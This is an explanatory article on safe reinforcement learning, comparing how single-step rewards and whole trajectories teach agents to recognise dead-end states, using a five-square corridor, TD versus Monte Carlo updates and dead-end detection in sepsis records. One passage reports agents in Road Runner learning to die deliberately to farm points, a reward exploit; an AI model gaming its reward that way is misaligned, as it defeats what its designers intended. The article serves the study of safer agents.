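# Learning to avoid dangerous states: whole trajectories and single-step rewards

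## Rewards, trajectories and what makes a state dangerous

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act from the consequences of its actions. The agent takes an action in one situation, lands in a new one and receives a number, the reward, that rates that step. Researchers have trained agents this way to play board games and video games and to control robots, and they use related methods on language models.

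Learning from single-step rewards has a weakness that matters for safety. Harm often comes some time after the mistake that made it certain, and the steps in between can look ordinary. An agent that relies on the reward for each step may enter a state it cannot recover from without receiving a low reward for that step. A whole trajectory contains both the mistake and the harm it led to. It is harder to say whether trajectories also teach an agent to recognise such states better than single-step rewards do, partly because people mean several different things by that question.

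### States, returns and values

The situation is the *state*, and the agent's rule for choosing actions is its *policy*, usually written π. A *trajectory* is a complete sequence of states, actions and, where someone recorded them, rewards. Adding up the rewards along a trajectory gives the *return*. From time t onward it is

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

where R<sub>t+1</sub> is the reward for the action at time t, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 1 the return is the plain sum.

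The *value* of a state is the return the agent can expect from that state onward if it follows a given policy. A state with a low reward can still have a high value because states with high rewards usually follow it, and the reverse can also happen. The agent needs values to choose actions, but they are much harder to obtain than rewards, because it has to estimate them from experience, while it receives rewards directly from the environment.

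### Five squares and a patch of ice

In a simple example, an agent moves along a corridor of five squares. On squares 1 to 4 it can step left or right, though a step left from square 1 leaves it where it is. Square 5 is ice. An agent that steps onto it slides off the edge at the next step, whatever action it chooses, and receives a reward of −1. Every other step gives a reward of 0, including the step from square 4 onto the ice.

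An agent that walks straight from square 1 to the edge collects the rewards 0, 0, 0, 0, −1. The table compares the reward for arriving on each square with the square's value under two policies, with γ = 1 and no limit on the length of the walk.

| Square | Reward for arriving | Value if the agent tosses a coin between left and right | Value if the agent always turns back at square 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
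| 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 5 (ice) | 0 | −1 | −1 |

The reward for arriving is the same at every square, so a learner that judged squares by it would rate the ice as highly as square 1. The coin-tossing column doesn't distinguish the ice either, because an agent that moves at random eventually reaches square 5 from anywhere, which makes every square worth −1. A square's value under a bad policy reflects both the danger of the square and the agent's poor choices. Only square 5 is worth −1 under every policy, including the best one.

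Discounting complicates this further. With γ = 0.9, the straight walk to the edge has a return of −1 from square 5 but only about −0.66 from square 1, because the fall is four steps further away.

### Where the harm is and where it becomes certain

The *failure set* consists of the states in which the harm has already happened. In the corridor, that is the drop beyond the edge. Square 5 is a *dead end* because failure follows whatever the agent does, although no harm has happened there yet. *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (Fatemi, Killian and colleagues, 2021) uses the term in this sense for patients in intensive care, where a patient is in a dead end if death will follow with probability 1 regardless of all future treatments. The paper formally distinguishes these states from the terminal states in which a patient's record ends.

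Other researchers make the same distinction in different terms. *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* (2024) divides all states into three non-overlapping groups: safe, irrecoverable and unsafe. A car one kilometre from the curb is safe, because many actions will keep it off the curb. A car that is too close to the curb and moving too fast to avoid it is in an irrecoverable state, even though it hasn't hit anything yet.

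People normally specify the failure set by hand, since they know what counts as damage. But dead ends, or irrecoverable states, depend on how the environment responds to the agent's actions, so they have to be calculated or learned from data. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) simplifies this by assuming that a violation follows within a fixed number of steps once the agent enters an irrecoverable state. A planner that looks that far ahead can then avoid irrecoverable states as well as unsafe ones. In the corridor, looking one step ahead is enough to recognise the ice.

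The delay can be much longer. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues report in *Trial without Error* (2017) that a player about to lose a point in the video game Pong often cannot save it, because the critical error came hundreds of frames earlier. In a toy problem from Fatemi and colleagues, an agent in a dead end may keep acting for a random number of steps before it reaches the "death gate", but those actions do not change the outcome. An alarm belongs on the square just before the dead end, where the agent can still turn back. In the corridor, this is square 4.

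The definition is also strict. If one in ten walkers could escape the ice, square 5 would no longer count as a dead end, but stepping on it would still be very dangerous. Many real hazards are probably like this, so a learner usually needs to know the probability of failure as well as whether a state is a dead end.

### Costs, and limits on them

So far the fall is just a negative reward, which a large enough positive reward can outweigh. If there is a coin worth 2 on the ice, the walk to the edge returns +1, and an agent that maximises return will take the coin and fall. Saunders and colleagues describe a similar case in the Atari game Road Runner, a known "Score Exploit". Agents learn to get themselves killed at a precise moment because dying makes them repeat part of the first level, where they earn more points than on the second.

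The usual remedy is to count harm separately, as a *cost*, and to put a limit on it, a *constraint*. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, present this constrained decision problem as the standard formulation of safe reinforcement learning, going back to work by Eitan Altman in 1999. With a single cost it reads

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d$$

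Here r is the reward and c the cost of taking action a in state s, 𝔼 is the average over the trajectories that policy π produces, and d is the limit on expected cost. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return among those that stay within this limit.

Many algorithms solve this by training the agent on the reward r − λc. They raise λ while the policy exceeds the cost limit and lower it when the policy is below the limit. This resembles an ordinary penalty, except that its size adjusts to the limit.

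The limit applies to the average cost, so a single walk can exceed it. Suppose the fall in the corridor has a cost of 1 instead of a reward of −1, the coin stays on the ice, and d = 0.1 without discounting. The best permitted policy then goes for the coin in one walk out of ten. *SB-TRPO* (2025) objects to positive limits because they permit some violations and rest on an arbitrary notion of acceptable risk. If the agent must never enter an unsafe state, for example because a crash could damage an expensive robot, the matching limit is zero. But learning algorithms need some slack to make progress, and the amount ranges from around 17 on the hardest navigation benchmarks to well below 1 on simple speed-control tasks.

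A stricter alternative is a limit that must hold at every step. Kushwaha and colleagues give the example of a robot's torque limit, where exceeding it even once can ruin the hardware. But a per-step limit, like a per-step reward, doesn't show that a state is dangerous if the harm comes later. An agent standing on the ice has not broken any limit yet, though no action can stop it from breaking one at the next step. The limit keeps the agent off square 5 only if the agent also considers what comes after that square.

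### Three questions in one

"Should the agent learn from whole trajectories or from single steps?" sounds like one question, but it contains at least three.

A label can apply to a single step or to a whole trajectory. In the corridor, the −1 applies to one step, the slide off the edge. If a referee watched the walk and wrote "failed" underneath, that label would apply to the whole trajectory and wouldn't show which step was the mistake. Some cases fall in between, such as when people compare short clips of an agent's behaviour.

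Learners that receive the same rewards can also differ in how they update their estimates. A learner can wait until the walk is over and then move the estimate for every square it visited toward the outcome, −1. Or it can correct the estimate for each square using its current estimate for the next square, which is called bootstrapping. If all estimates start at 0 and the agent bootstraps as it walks, the first fall changes only the estimate for square 5. The estimate for square 4 can change only on a later visit.

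The agent can learn from its own experience, by falling off the edge, or from the experience of others. It can study a log of other walkers, a demonstration by someone who knows the corridor, or a story about a person who slipped. It may then learn where the danger is without ever falling.

A single system can use whole trajectories in one respect and single steps in another. Fatemi and colleagues worked from hospital records of patients with sepsis, so they learned from other people's experience, recorded as complete trajectories. They labelled each stay by its outcome, entered as a reward on the final transition only. Yet they trained their networks with Q-learning, which bootstraps from one step to the next. Saunders and colleagues had a person watch an agent play and block dangerous moves, which gave a label for every step. They then trained a classifier, the "Blocker", to imitate those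 decisions without estimating future return. Calling either method "trajectory-based" or "step-based" would leave out most of how it works. If a method that learns from demonstrations beats one that learns from its own rewards, the advantage may have nothing to do with using whole trajectories.

### What learning by trial costs

The source of the experience matters so much because, without another source, the agent has to learn from its own accidents. A model-free agent, which learns without a model of how the world works, cannot learn that an action is catastrophic until it has tried that action or a similar one. In the corridor, every reward is 0 until the first fall.

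Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018) wrote in *AGI Safety Literature Review* that a standard agent of that time, such as the Atari-playing DQN, would make on the order of a million catastrophic mistakes during training. The figure is dated and less precise than it seems. They credit it to Saunders and colleagues, who mention "millions" only when remarking that nobody minds how often an Atari agent dies. Their experiments recorded more than ten thousand catastrophes per game for agents without oversight. Some of these catastrophes were also artificial. In Pong, the researchers declared the bottom of the screen off limits, and an agent without oversight had no reason to avoid it.

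Saunders and colleagues penalised each catastrophe in Pong more heavily than any achievable score could offset, but the agent never quite stopped causing them. To find out why, they measured how often an agent under the Blocker's protection *attempted* a catastrophe after long training. The rate was 0.012 per game. Removing the randomness from the agent's choices while it went on learning did not help (0.079), but switching off learning cut the rate to 0.003, and doing both brought it to zero. Continued learning was therefore the likely cause, with the agent repeatedly forgetting the danger as it trained. Even after the agent had mastered the game, the probability it gave to a catastrophic move drifted between one in a billion and 0.3. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues had found the same pattern in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (2016), with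 agents periodically returning to catastrophic states they had forgotten.

Human blocking prevented every catastrophe in Pong and Space Invaders, and in Road Runner it cut deaths from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame. But these were easy cases, because the researchers chose only catastrophes that a player can avert at the last moment, so the overseer never had to spot a dead end far in advance. Even so, human time was already a problem. Labelling for Pong took about four hours with a beginner agent that blundered constantly. The researchers calculated that collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days with an agent that already avoided most catastrophes.

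*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) states the requirement as the safe exploration problem, in which the agent must respect safety constraints while it is learning as well as afterwards. The test is a small island where a robot that is not waterproof must reach a goal. Unlike the walker in the corridor, the robot receives its distance to the nearest water at every step, so it has a warning before it enters the water.

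An agent that learns in a simulator can fail without hurting anybody, as *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) points out. Agents that learn in the real environment still face the problem, but the methods for them have improved a lot since 2018. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) start the agent off with a cautious policy obtained from stored data or a simulator. Before each action, their algorithm adds the cost so far to a pessimistic forecast of the cost of taking that action and following the cautious policy from then on. If the sum reaches the limit, the cautious policy takes over immediately. In the corridor, with a limit below 1, that would happen on square 4, the last place where the cautious policy can help. The researchers prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the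 limit throughout learning, and they tested the method on physical hardware. The proof assumes, among other things, that the cautious policy is safe to begin with, so the agent can't get its first knowledge of the danger from its own accidents.

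## How news of a failure reaches the states before it

A fall in the corridor can help the agent next time only if it lowers the estimates for earlier squares. How many falls that takes depends on the update rule. Each of the two basic rules does better than the other in one of the two small examples below, and researchers still dispute which works better on large problems.

### Four ways to update an estimate

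Each rule keeps an estimate V(s) for every state and moves it part of the way toward a target after new experience. The learning rate α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves.

*Monte Carlo* learning uses the return that the agent actually obtained as the target:

$$V(S_t) \leftarrow V(S_t) + \alpha\,\big[\,G_t - V(S_t)\,\big]$$

This learner waits until the walk is over. It can work even when it receives only one total for the whole episode, though having only a total creates other problems.

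*One-step temporal-difference learning*, which Richard Sutton set out in 1988, needs only the next reward and the next state:

$$V(S_t) \leftarrow V(S_t) + \alpha\,\big[\,R_{t+1} + \gamma V(S_{t+1}) - V(S_t)\,\big]$$

The expression in brackets is the temporal-difference error, δ<sub>t</sub>. It compares the return estimated in one state with the return estimated a step later. This is the simplest form of bootstrapping. Its weakness is that the target contains V(S<sub>t+1</sub>), which may itself be wrong.

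Between these two rules lie the *n-step returns*, which add up n real rewards before they fall back on an estimate:

$$G_{t:t+n} = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{n-1} R_{t+n} + \gamma^{n} V(S_{t+n})$$

This is the one-step target when n = 1 and the Monte Carlo target when n is large enough to reach the end of the trajectory.

*Eligibility traces* blend the n-step returns of every length. The agent keeps a marker e(s) for each state, which goes up by 1 whenever the agent visits the state and shrinks by the factor γλ at every step. It then applies each new error to all states at once, in proportion to their markers:

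$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,\delta_t\,e_t(s) \quad \text{for every state } s$$

With λ = 0, only the current state's estimate changes, as in one-step learning. With λ = 1, the result is Monte Carlo learning, or very close to it if the estimates change during the trajectory.

### Five falls or one

Suppose all five squares start with an estimate of 0, α is 0.5, there is no discounting, and the agent always walks straight to the ice. For a one-step learner, the first fall changes only square 5, whose estimate moves halfway to the target of −1, reaching −0.5. On the second walk, square 4's estimate moves halfway to −0.5, reaching −0.25. The negative estimates spread back one square per fall.

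| Falls so far | Square 1 | Square 2 | Square 3 | Square 4 | Square 5 (ice) | Monte Carlo, every square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.75 | −0.75 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | −0.13 | −0.50 | −0.88 | −0.88 |
| 4 | 0 | −0.06 | −0.31 | −0.69 | −0.94 | −0.94 |
| 5 | −0.03 | −0.19 | −0.50 | −0.81 | −0.97 | −0.97 |

The estimate for square 1 doesn't change until the fifth fall, when it reaches only about −0.03. Monte Carlo learning sets the estimates for all five squares to −0.5 after one fall, because the return from each was −1.

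The intermediate rules give results between these two. A two-step learner changes the values of squares 4 and 5 on the first fall and reaches square 1 on the third. With eligibility traces and λ = 0.8, the first fall lowers the value of every square, by amounts that shrink from 0.5 on the ice to 0.4 on square 4 and about 0.2 on square 1.

The one-step learner's delay comes partly from using each step only once. If the agent stores the first walk and replays its steps from last to first, square 1 reaches −0.03 after one fall. If it replays the walk until the values stop changing, all five squares settle at −1. Most modern bootstrapping systems store and replay experience, so for them the delay leads to extra computation more than to extra accidents.

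The correct value of every square is −1 for an agent that always walks to the ice, so the Monte Carlo estimates are at least as close to correct as the one-step estimates on every square throughout the table. But they don't distinguish the ice from the other squares. The one-step estimates do after three falls, with −0.88 on the ice and 0 at the far end, but only because learning is incomplete, and the difference disappears as the falls continue. Under either rule, the agent can learn that square 4 is still safe only from experience of turning back there.

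### Two doors into the same junction

Suppose a log contains 100 trajectories that pass through a junction M. Ten end in disaster, with a return of −1, and the other 90 end safely, with a return of 0. Ninety-nine of the trajectories enter M by door A, and the remaining one, which ends safely, enters by door B.

Monte Carlo learning averages the returns that followed each state. That gives −0.10 for M, about −0.101 for door A and exactly 0 for door B, so it rates door B as perfectly safe because the only traveller who went through it was lucky. A bootstrapping learner that goes through the same records until its estimates settle gives door B the same estimate as M, −0.10, because in those records door B always leads to M with no reward.

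If the risk at M is one in ten whichever door people use, the bootstrapped estimate is much better. With a single traveller through B, Monte Carlo learning rates the door as harmless if the traveller survives, which happens nine times out of ten, and as certain death otherwise. Over many repetitions these estimates average −0.10, so they have no *bias*, but they have a large *variance*, with a typical error of 0.3. The bootstrapped estimate uses all 100 outcomes at M and has a typical error of only 0.03.

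But suppose everyone who comes through B arrives too fast to stop, and falls. If one traveller in a hundred still uses that door, the share of disasters at M is about 11%. Bootstrapping then gives door B a value of about −0.11, and collecting more records doesn't correct it. Monte Carlo learning gives B the right value, −1, from the first traveller. The bootstrapped estimate is now biased because bootstrapping relies on the *Markov property*, which says that only the current state affects what happens next, and "at M" leaves out how fast the traveller is moving. Adding speed to the state would fix this, but the agent would then have to learn about fast arrivals from one record in a hundred.

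In the corridor, the one-step learner's bias comes instead from its initial estimates of 0, which repeated falls gradually correct. Because every walk ends the same way, Monte Carlo learning has no variance to offset its advantage.

### How much pooling helps

Cheikhi and Russo (2023), in *On the Statistical Benefits of Temporal Difference Learning*, worked out exactly how much a bootstrapping learner gains from combining records in this way. Their setting is simple. There is a finite number of states with a separate estimate for each, the policy is fixed, the Markov property holds, and the learner has a batch of independent trajectories. As the batch grows, the ratio of the two squared errors approaches a single number:

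$$\lim_{n\to\infty} \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat V_{\mathrm{TD}}(s)-V(s))^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat V_{\mathrm{MC}}(s)-V(s))^2\big]} = C(s)$$

Here n is the number of trajectories, and the hats mark estimates from temporal-difference (TD) and Monte Carlo (MC) learning. C(s) is a weighted average, over the states that follow s, of the share of visits that come from trajectories that went through s first. A state gets more weight if trajectories from s visit it often and if what happens there is very uncertain. For door B, all the uncertainty is at M, and one in a hundred visits to M came through B, so C is 0.01 and bootstrapping cuts the squared error by a factor of 100. For door A, C is 0.99, so bootstrapping hardly reduces the error. Bootstrapping therefore helps most when a rarely visited state leads to states that are visited often.

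Cheikhi and Russo also simulated a random process with five states at each stage and up to 120 steps, using 2,000 trajectories at a time. At 120 steps, bootstrapping reduced the squared error of a starting state's value about fivefold compared with Monte Carlo. It reduced the squared error of the difference between two starting states' values by up to a hundredfold. The Monte Carlo error for this difference grew in proportion to the length of the process, while the bootstrapping error stayed level.

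An agent has to choose between options, so it often needs the difference in danger between them. Once two trajectories reach a common state, a bootstrapping learner uses the same estimate for the rest of both, so any error in that estimate cancels out in the comparison. It will rate doors A and B as equally dangerous even if its estimate for M is badly off, whereas the Monte Carlo learner prefers B for no good reason.

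The gain disappears if trajectories don't meet. In a 20-step process where two starting points led to a common state, the advantage shrank as the meeting point moved toward the end, and at the end both methods gave identical estimates. The gain also disappears if the state records too much history. If the state at M includes which door the learner came through, trajectories through doors A and B no longer meet there, and the learner can't combine their results. The theorem also doesn't cover neural networks, which estimate values for unvisited states.

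### Whose future does the value describe?

So far the policy has been fixed. An agent that is still choosing its actions needs a value Q(s,a) for each action a in each state s, and it has to decide what to assume about its own later behaviour. Two one-step rules differ only on this point. *Sarsa* uses the action A<sub>t+1</sub> that the agent really takes next, and *Q-learning* uses the best-looking action available:

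$$\text{Sarsa target: } R_{t+1} + \gamma\, Q(S_{t+1}, A_{t+1})$$

$$\text{Q-learning target: } R_{t+1} + \gamma \max_{a} Q(S_{t+1}, a)$$

The standard comparison uses a small grid with a cliff along the bottom edge, between the start and the goal. The agent loses 1 point for every step and 100 for a fall, which also sends it back to the start. Both learners usually take the action that looks best, but one time in ten they pick a direction at random.

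Q-learning learns the shortest route, which runs along the cliff edge, and occasionally falls off when it makes a random move. Sarsa learns a longer route further up the grid and scores better during training. On the edge, one random move in four goes over the cliff, so each step has a 2.5% chance of a fall and loses 2.5 points on average. Ten such steps lose about 25 points, while walking one row higher adds only two steps to the whole trip. If the agents gradually stop making random moves, both end up taking the route along the edge.

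Sarsa is cautious in this example because its values include the effects of the agent's own mistakes. The caution doesn't come from learning on whole trajectories, since both rules use only the next step to update a value. Including the mistakes is useful while the agent still makes them, but the values then don't separate the danger of the place from the agent's mistakes, as with the coin-tossing walker.

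Q-learning separates the two better. Suppose the walker in the corridor sometimes turns back at square 4. Q-learning eventually rates the step onto the ice at −1 and the step back at 0, so the best action on square 4 is worth 0 and the low value doesn't spread to square 3. A low value passes back through a state only if all the actions there are bad. But the agent has to try them all. Until it has stepped left on the ice, that action keeps its initial estimate of 0 and the ice looks harmless.

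Taking the maximum also makes Q-learning overestimate values when its estimates are noisy. Suppose an agent can either stop with a reward of 0 or enter a state with many possible actions, each worth −0.1 on average but with a large random spread. After a few tries, some of those actions look good by luck, and the maximum selects them. In a standard simulation, Q-learning at first enters the state much more often than it stops, and late in training it still enters about 5% more often than it should. The same error can make a state look safe when every action available there is slightly dangerous. *Double Q-learning* largely corrects this error by choosing the best action with one set of estimates and scoring it with another.

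### Pixels instead of squares

The belief that bootstrapping learns faster came mostly from problems about as small as these. Amiranashvili, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2018) tested it in *TD or not TD* with neural networks that learned from images in Atari games and in three-dimensional mazes built on the video game Doom. Their Monte Carlo learner added up rewards over a fixed number of steps, usually 32. This limits the variance but leaves out any later consequences.

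In the mazes, where the agent had to collect health kits to survive, this learner matched or beat the bootstrapping methods in most tests. It coped better with noisy rewards and with mazes whose wall textures kept changing. Delaying the effect of each kit by two steps, about 0.2 seconds of play, reduced performance by 8 to 12% for this learner and for 20-step bootstrapping, and by 30 to 40% for 5-step bootstrapping. At a delay of 32 steps, every method's performance collapsed. Among the bootstrapping variants, 20 steps worked better than shorter or longer stretches.

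One reason seems to be that Monte Carlo targets are better for training the visual layers of a network. Amiranashvili and colleagues trained these layers with one method, froze them and then trained the rest of the network afresh. In a combat task, a 20-step bootstrapping learner scored 18.0 with visual layers trained by its own method and 31.8 with layers trained by Monte Carlo. Monte Carlo targets are steadier because they come from real outcomes rather than from estimates that keep changing during training.

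In one test, each episode ended with the first health kit, so the only reward came on the last step, much as a death or a crash ends an episode in a safety problem. Bootstrapping over 20 steps reached an average health of 75.9, while the Monte Carlo learner reached only 43.3. The researchers attributed the gap to the Monte Carlo learner's fixed horizon, because the final reward entered just one of its updates per episode. An ordinary Monte Carlo learner follows each trajectory to its end and would not have this problem, so the result is stronger evidence against cutting trajectories short than against learning from outcomes.

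These experiments are eight years old, and the agents learned from their own play. Much of the newer evidence comes from *offline* reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns from a fixed log and cannot try actions itself.

### Errors that grow with distance

Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, tested whether more data alone is enough to solve long tasks. They generated logs of up to a billion steps, about a thousand times the usual size, for four difficult simulated robot tasks. One task involves moving eight cubes into position, two involve a button puzzle, and in the last a humanoid robot finds its way through a giant maze. They removed other difficulties, such as image recognition. None of the four standard methods they tried solved all the tasks, and all four failed completely on the eight-cube task. Success rates often levelled off well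 below 100% as the data grew. A network 35 times larger, with 591 million parameters, helped on some tasks but didn't solve the problem.

To find the cause, Park and colleagues built a task like a very long version of the corridor, with 256 to 4,096 states in a row and two actions in each. The correct action moves the agent forward, the wrong one sends it back to the start, and every step gives a reward of -1 until the agent reaches the goal. They compared one-step learning with 64-step learning on data that covered every state evenly. The one-step learner did worse as the row got longer, and its errors increased with distance from the end.

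Its temporal-difference errors, however, were about as small as those of the 64-step learner. Each estimate agreed well with the next, but small errors had added up over hundreds of steps, so the estimates near the start were far from the true values. Anyone who monitored only the training error would have missed this. There is no obvious reason why the same thing wouldn't happen with a distant failure. If it does, the estimates are least reliable in early states, where the agent has the most time to avoid the failure.

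Switching from one-step to n-step returns, with nothing else changed, improved the results on many of the robot tasks. On the eight-cube task, methods only scored above zero if they also broke the *policy* into stages, first choosing an intermediate state to aim for and then the actions to get there. SHARSA, the researchers' own method, makes both changes and was the only one to make real progress on all four tasks, but no method mastered them all with a billion steps of data.

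### When the log contains other people's mistakes

Longer returns have their own drawback when the data comes from another agent, because they can penalize a harmless early step for a later mistake. Suppose a log contains a walker who steps from square 2 to square 3 and then carelessly continues onto the ice. The four-step return for that first step is −1, although a careful agent could still have turned back on square 3 or square 4. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (2026) makes the general point that, with logged data, it is unclear which policy an n-step value describes.

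Abraham, Shi and Finn (2026), in *Long-Horizon Q-Learning*, try to use long trajectories without this side effect. They start from the fact that an agent acting optimally does at least as well, on average, as one that copies the recorded actions for a while and only then acts optimally. If Q* is the value under the best possible policy, then for any later time j

$$Q^*(s_i,a_i) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{u=i}^{j-1}\gamma^{u-i} r_u + \gamma^{j-i}\max_a Q^*(s_j,a)\Big]$$

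The learner makes ordinary one-step updates and adds a penalty whenever its estimates violate this inequality along a recorded trajectory. A second penalty lowers a later estimate that is too high to be consistent with the earlier ones.

Under this inequality, a recorded walk that turns back at square 4 shows that the square is worth at least 0, and the penalty raises any estimate below 0. But a recorded walk that ends in a fall shows only that the square is worth at least −1, which was already known. So the careless walker no longer lowers the estimate for square 2, and the effect of the fall spreads backward only through the one-step updates.

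This reasoning is sound if the same actions always have the same result, but at junction M they don't. Each survivor there would push the estimates up toward 0, while the ten disasters would not push them back down through this penalty, as if the agent could repeat a lucky escape at will. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that their method is biased in random environments.

On robot manipulation and navigation tasks, their method consistently beat both one-step and n-step learning, with a similar running time. In the giant humanoid maze, n-step learning got worse as n increased, while their method worked with segments of 64 steps. This is hard to reconcile with the gains from n-step returns that Park and colleagues reported. The two teams used different training set-ups, and the quality of the logged actions probably matters too, since Park and colleagues say that n-step methods assume nearly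 optimal behaviour within each short segment.

Other recent work finds similar limits. *Horizon Adaptive Offline Policy Learning via Value Stitching* (2026) gives an example in which a fixed three-step horizon prevents the agent from finding the best behaviour, because it hides critical decisions over shorter distances. Turning back on square 4 is a decision of this kind. The paper proposes letting the horizon vary. *Variance-Averse n-Step Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sparse Long-Horizon Environments* (2026) aims to suppress targets that vary too much to be reliable. That may need care where safety matters, since rare disasters can also make returns vary. According to *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers still know little about what is lost in general when a method shortens the horizon.

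### Halving the trajectory

A more radical idea is to combine values from pieces of the trajectory instead of passing them back in order. *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) splits a recorded segment at its midpoint and keeps halving the pieces down to single steps. The learner estimates the shortest pieces first, then combines them in pairs. A segment of 4,096 steps needs only 12 rounds of combination, because 2<sup>12</sup> = 4,096, so errors have far fewer chances to build up. *Transitive RL* (2025), an earlier method that also joins pieces, did better on long tasks than standard bootstrapping or Monte Carlo learning.

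Both methods estimate how quickly an agent can get from one state to another, which suits tasks with a goal to reach. *Transitive RL* lists two open questions: whether the approach extends to rewards in general, and whether it can give unbiased values when outcomes are random. A learner that has to estimate the chance of disaster at junction M needs at least the unbiased values.

### Trajectories that never meet

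The case for bootstrapping at the junction assumes that 100 travellers pass through exactly the same state, which almost never happens when states are camera images or a robot's joint angles. *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* (Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues, 2025) therefore tests whether bootstrapping is needed to combine pieces of different trajectories. Its agents moved boxes around a grid. In one test, they practised moving boxes between neighbouring quarters of the grid, then had to move them to the diagonally opposite quarter, which they had never done in one go.

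Monte Carlo learners could also combine experience, probably because a neural network gives similar values to similar states. A network that treats doors A and B as alike will give B a value of roughly −0.10 even if it trains only on final outcomes. Bootstrapping did slightly better, but this difference was much smaller than the difference between small and large networks. Performance dropped quickly when the agent had to coordinate several boxes, and even bootstrapping could fail when the route led through arrangements the agent had never seen.

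The experiment has no dead ends, however. In Sokoban, the puzzle game that inspired it, a player pushes boxes and can get one stuck for good. Bortkiewicz and colleagues let their agents lift the boxes instead, so that no move would be irreversible. This kind of generalisation is most likely to go wrong at dead ends. Squares 4 and 5 of the corridor are one step apart and may look almost the same. If a network gives them similar values, the agent will either avoid a safe square or walk onto the ice.

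## Recognising states from which failure cannot be avoided

Squares 4 and 5 of the corridor may look almost the same, but an agent on square 4 can still escape. A value function can measure this difference directly if its rewards record only failure. The agent receives −1 for the step into the failure set and 0 for every other step, without discounting. A trajectory that ends in failure then has a return of −1 and any other trajectory has a return of 0, so the expected return is the probability of failure with a minus sign. Under the best possible policy, the value is

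$$V_D^*(s) = -\min_{\pi}\,\Pr(\text{failure}\mid s,\pi)$$

A dead end has a value of exactly −1, and a state with any chance of escape has a higher value. How long the harm takes to occur makes no difference, because the −1 is not discounted.

### A slippery square

Suppose that turning back on square 4 now works only with probability 0.8, and that otherwise the agent slides onto the ice. All other steps work as before. The two actions on square 4 are then worth

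$$Q_D^*(4,\text{right}) = -1$$

$$Q_D^*(4,\text{left}) = 0.2\times(-1) + 0.8\times 0 = -0.2$$

The 0 in the second line is the value of square 3, where the agent can step left and stay away from the ice permanently. The value of square 4 is that of the better of its two actions, −0.2, because even an agent that acts perfectly from there has a one-in-five chance of falling. The step from square 3 to square 4 also has a value of −0.2, so the agent can detect the risk before taking that step.

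### Capping the probability of risky actions

In *Dead-ends and Secure Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Fatemi, Sharma and colleagues (2019) proposed a value function of this kind to keep an exploring agent out of dead ends. Two years later, Fatemi and colleagues adapted it to hospital records under the name Dead-end Discovery. The method identifies treatments to avoid rather than the best one. A bad treatment can be recognised from its own results, but finding the best treatment requires knowing how all the alternatives turn out, which records of past cases rarely include.

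Avoidance is also the easier problem mathematically, because a dead end leads only to other dead ends or to failure, so its value doesn't depend on estimates for the rest of the environment. The safety guarantee holds if the estimates for dead ends are correct and any errors in the other estimates make them too low. As the previous section explained, Q-learning tends to overestimate values, which here causes it to miss hazards.

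The risk of an action has three parts:

$$-Q_D^* = P_D + F_D + M_D$$

P<sub>D</sub> is the probability that the action leads straight into a dead end, and F<sub>D</sub> is the probability that it leads straight to failure. M<sub>D</sub> is the probability that the next state is neither a dead end nor a failure, but failure follows later even if the agent takes the best possible actions. For turning back on square 4, P<sub>D</sub> = 0.2 and the other two probabilities are zero. For stepping right from square 3, M<sub>D</sub> = 0.2, because square 4 isn't a dead end but the agent may still slip into one from there.

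Fatemi and colleagues want a policy to avoid each action in proportion to its danger. If an action leads to a dead end or to immediate failure with a probability of at least 80%, the policy should choose it at most 20% of the time. Nobody knows P<sub>D</sub> and F<sub>D</sub> in advance, but the agent can learn Q<sub>D</sub>, and the following rule is enough:

$$\pi(s,a) \le 1 + Q_D^*(s,a)$$

The right-hand side is the highest achievable probability of avoiding failure after action a. On square 4, this cap is 0 for stepping right and 0.8 for turning back. The caps sum to 0.8, but the probabilities of the two actions must sum to 1, so no policy can satisfy the rule there.

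*Secure Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, a patent application by two of the researchers (Van Seijen and Fatemi Booshehri, 2020), describes a practical way to set each action's probability, which is to divide its cap by the sum of all the caps. If every cap is 0, the agent chooses at random. On square 4, turning back then has probability 1. On square 3, where the caps are 1 for left and 0.8 for right, the agent steps left about 56% of the time. The division works less well when every action is dangerous. If two actions carry risks of 0.90 and 0.95, the agent takes the riskier one a third of the time, although it could always take the safer one.

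All estimates start at 0, so every cap starts at 1 and every action is equally likely at first. The patent application calls this a "presumption of innocence". An exploring agent therefore has to fail before the caps can protect it, unless someone else's failures have already been recorded.

### The Life-Gate test

Dead-end Discovery trains a second value function, Q<sub>R</sub>, with a reward of +1 for reaching a good outcome and 0 otherwise. Q<sub>R</sub> is the highest achievable probability of success. If every trajectory ends in either success or failure, Q<sub>R</sub> equals 1 + Q<sub>D</sub> and adds no information in theory. But learned estimates contain errors, and two separately trained networks may make different ones. The method flags a state only if both estimates indicate danger.

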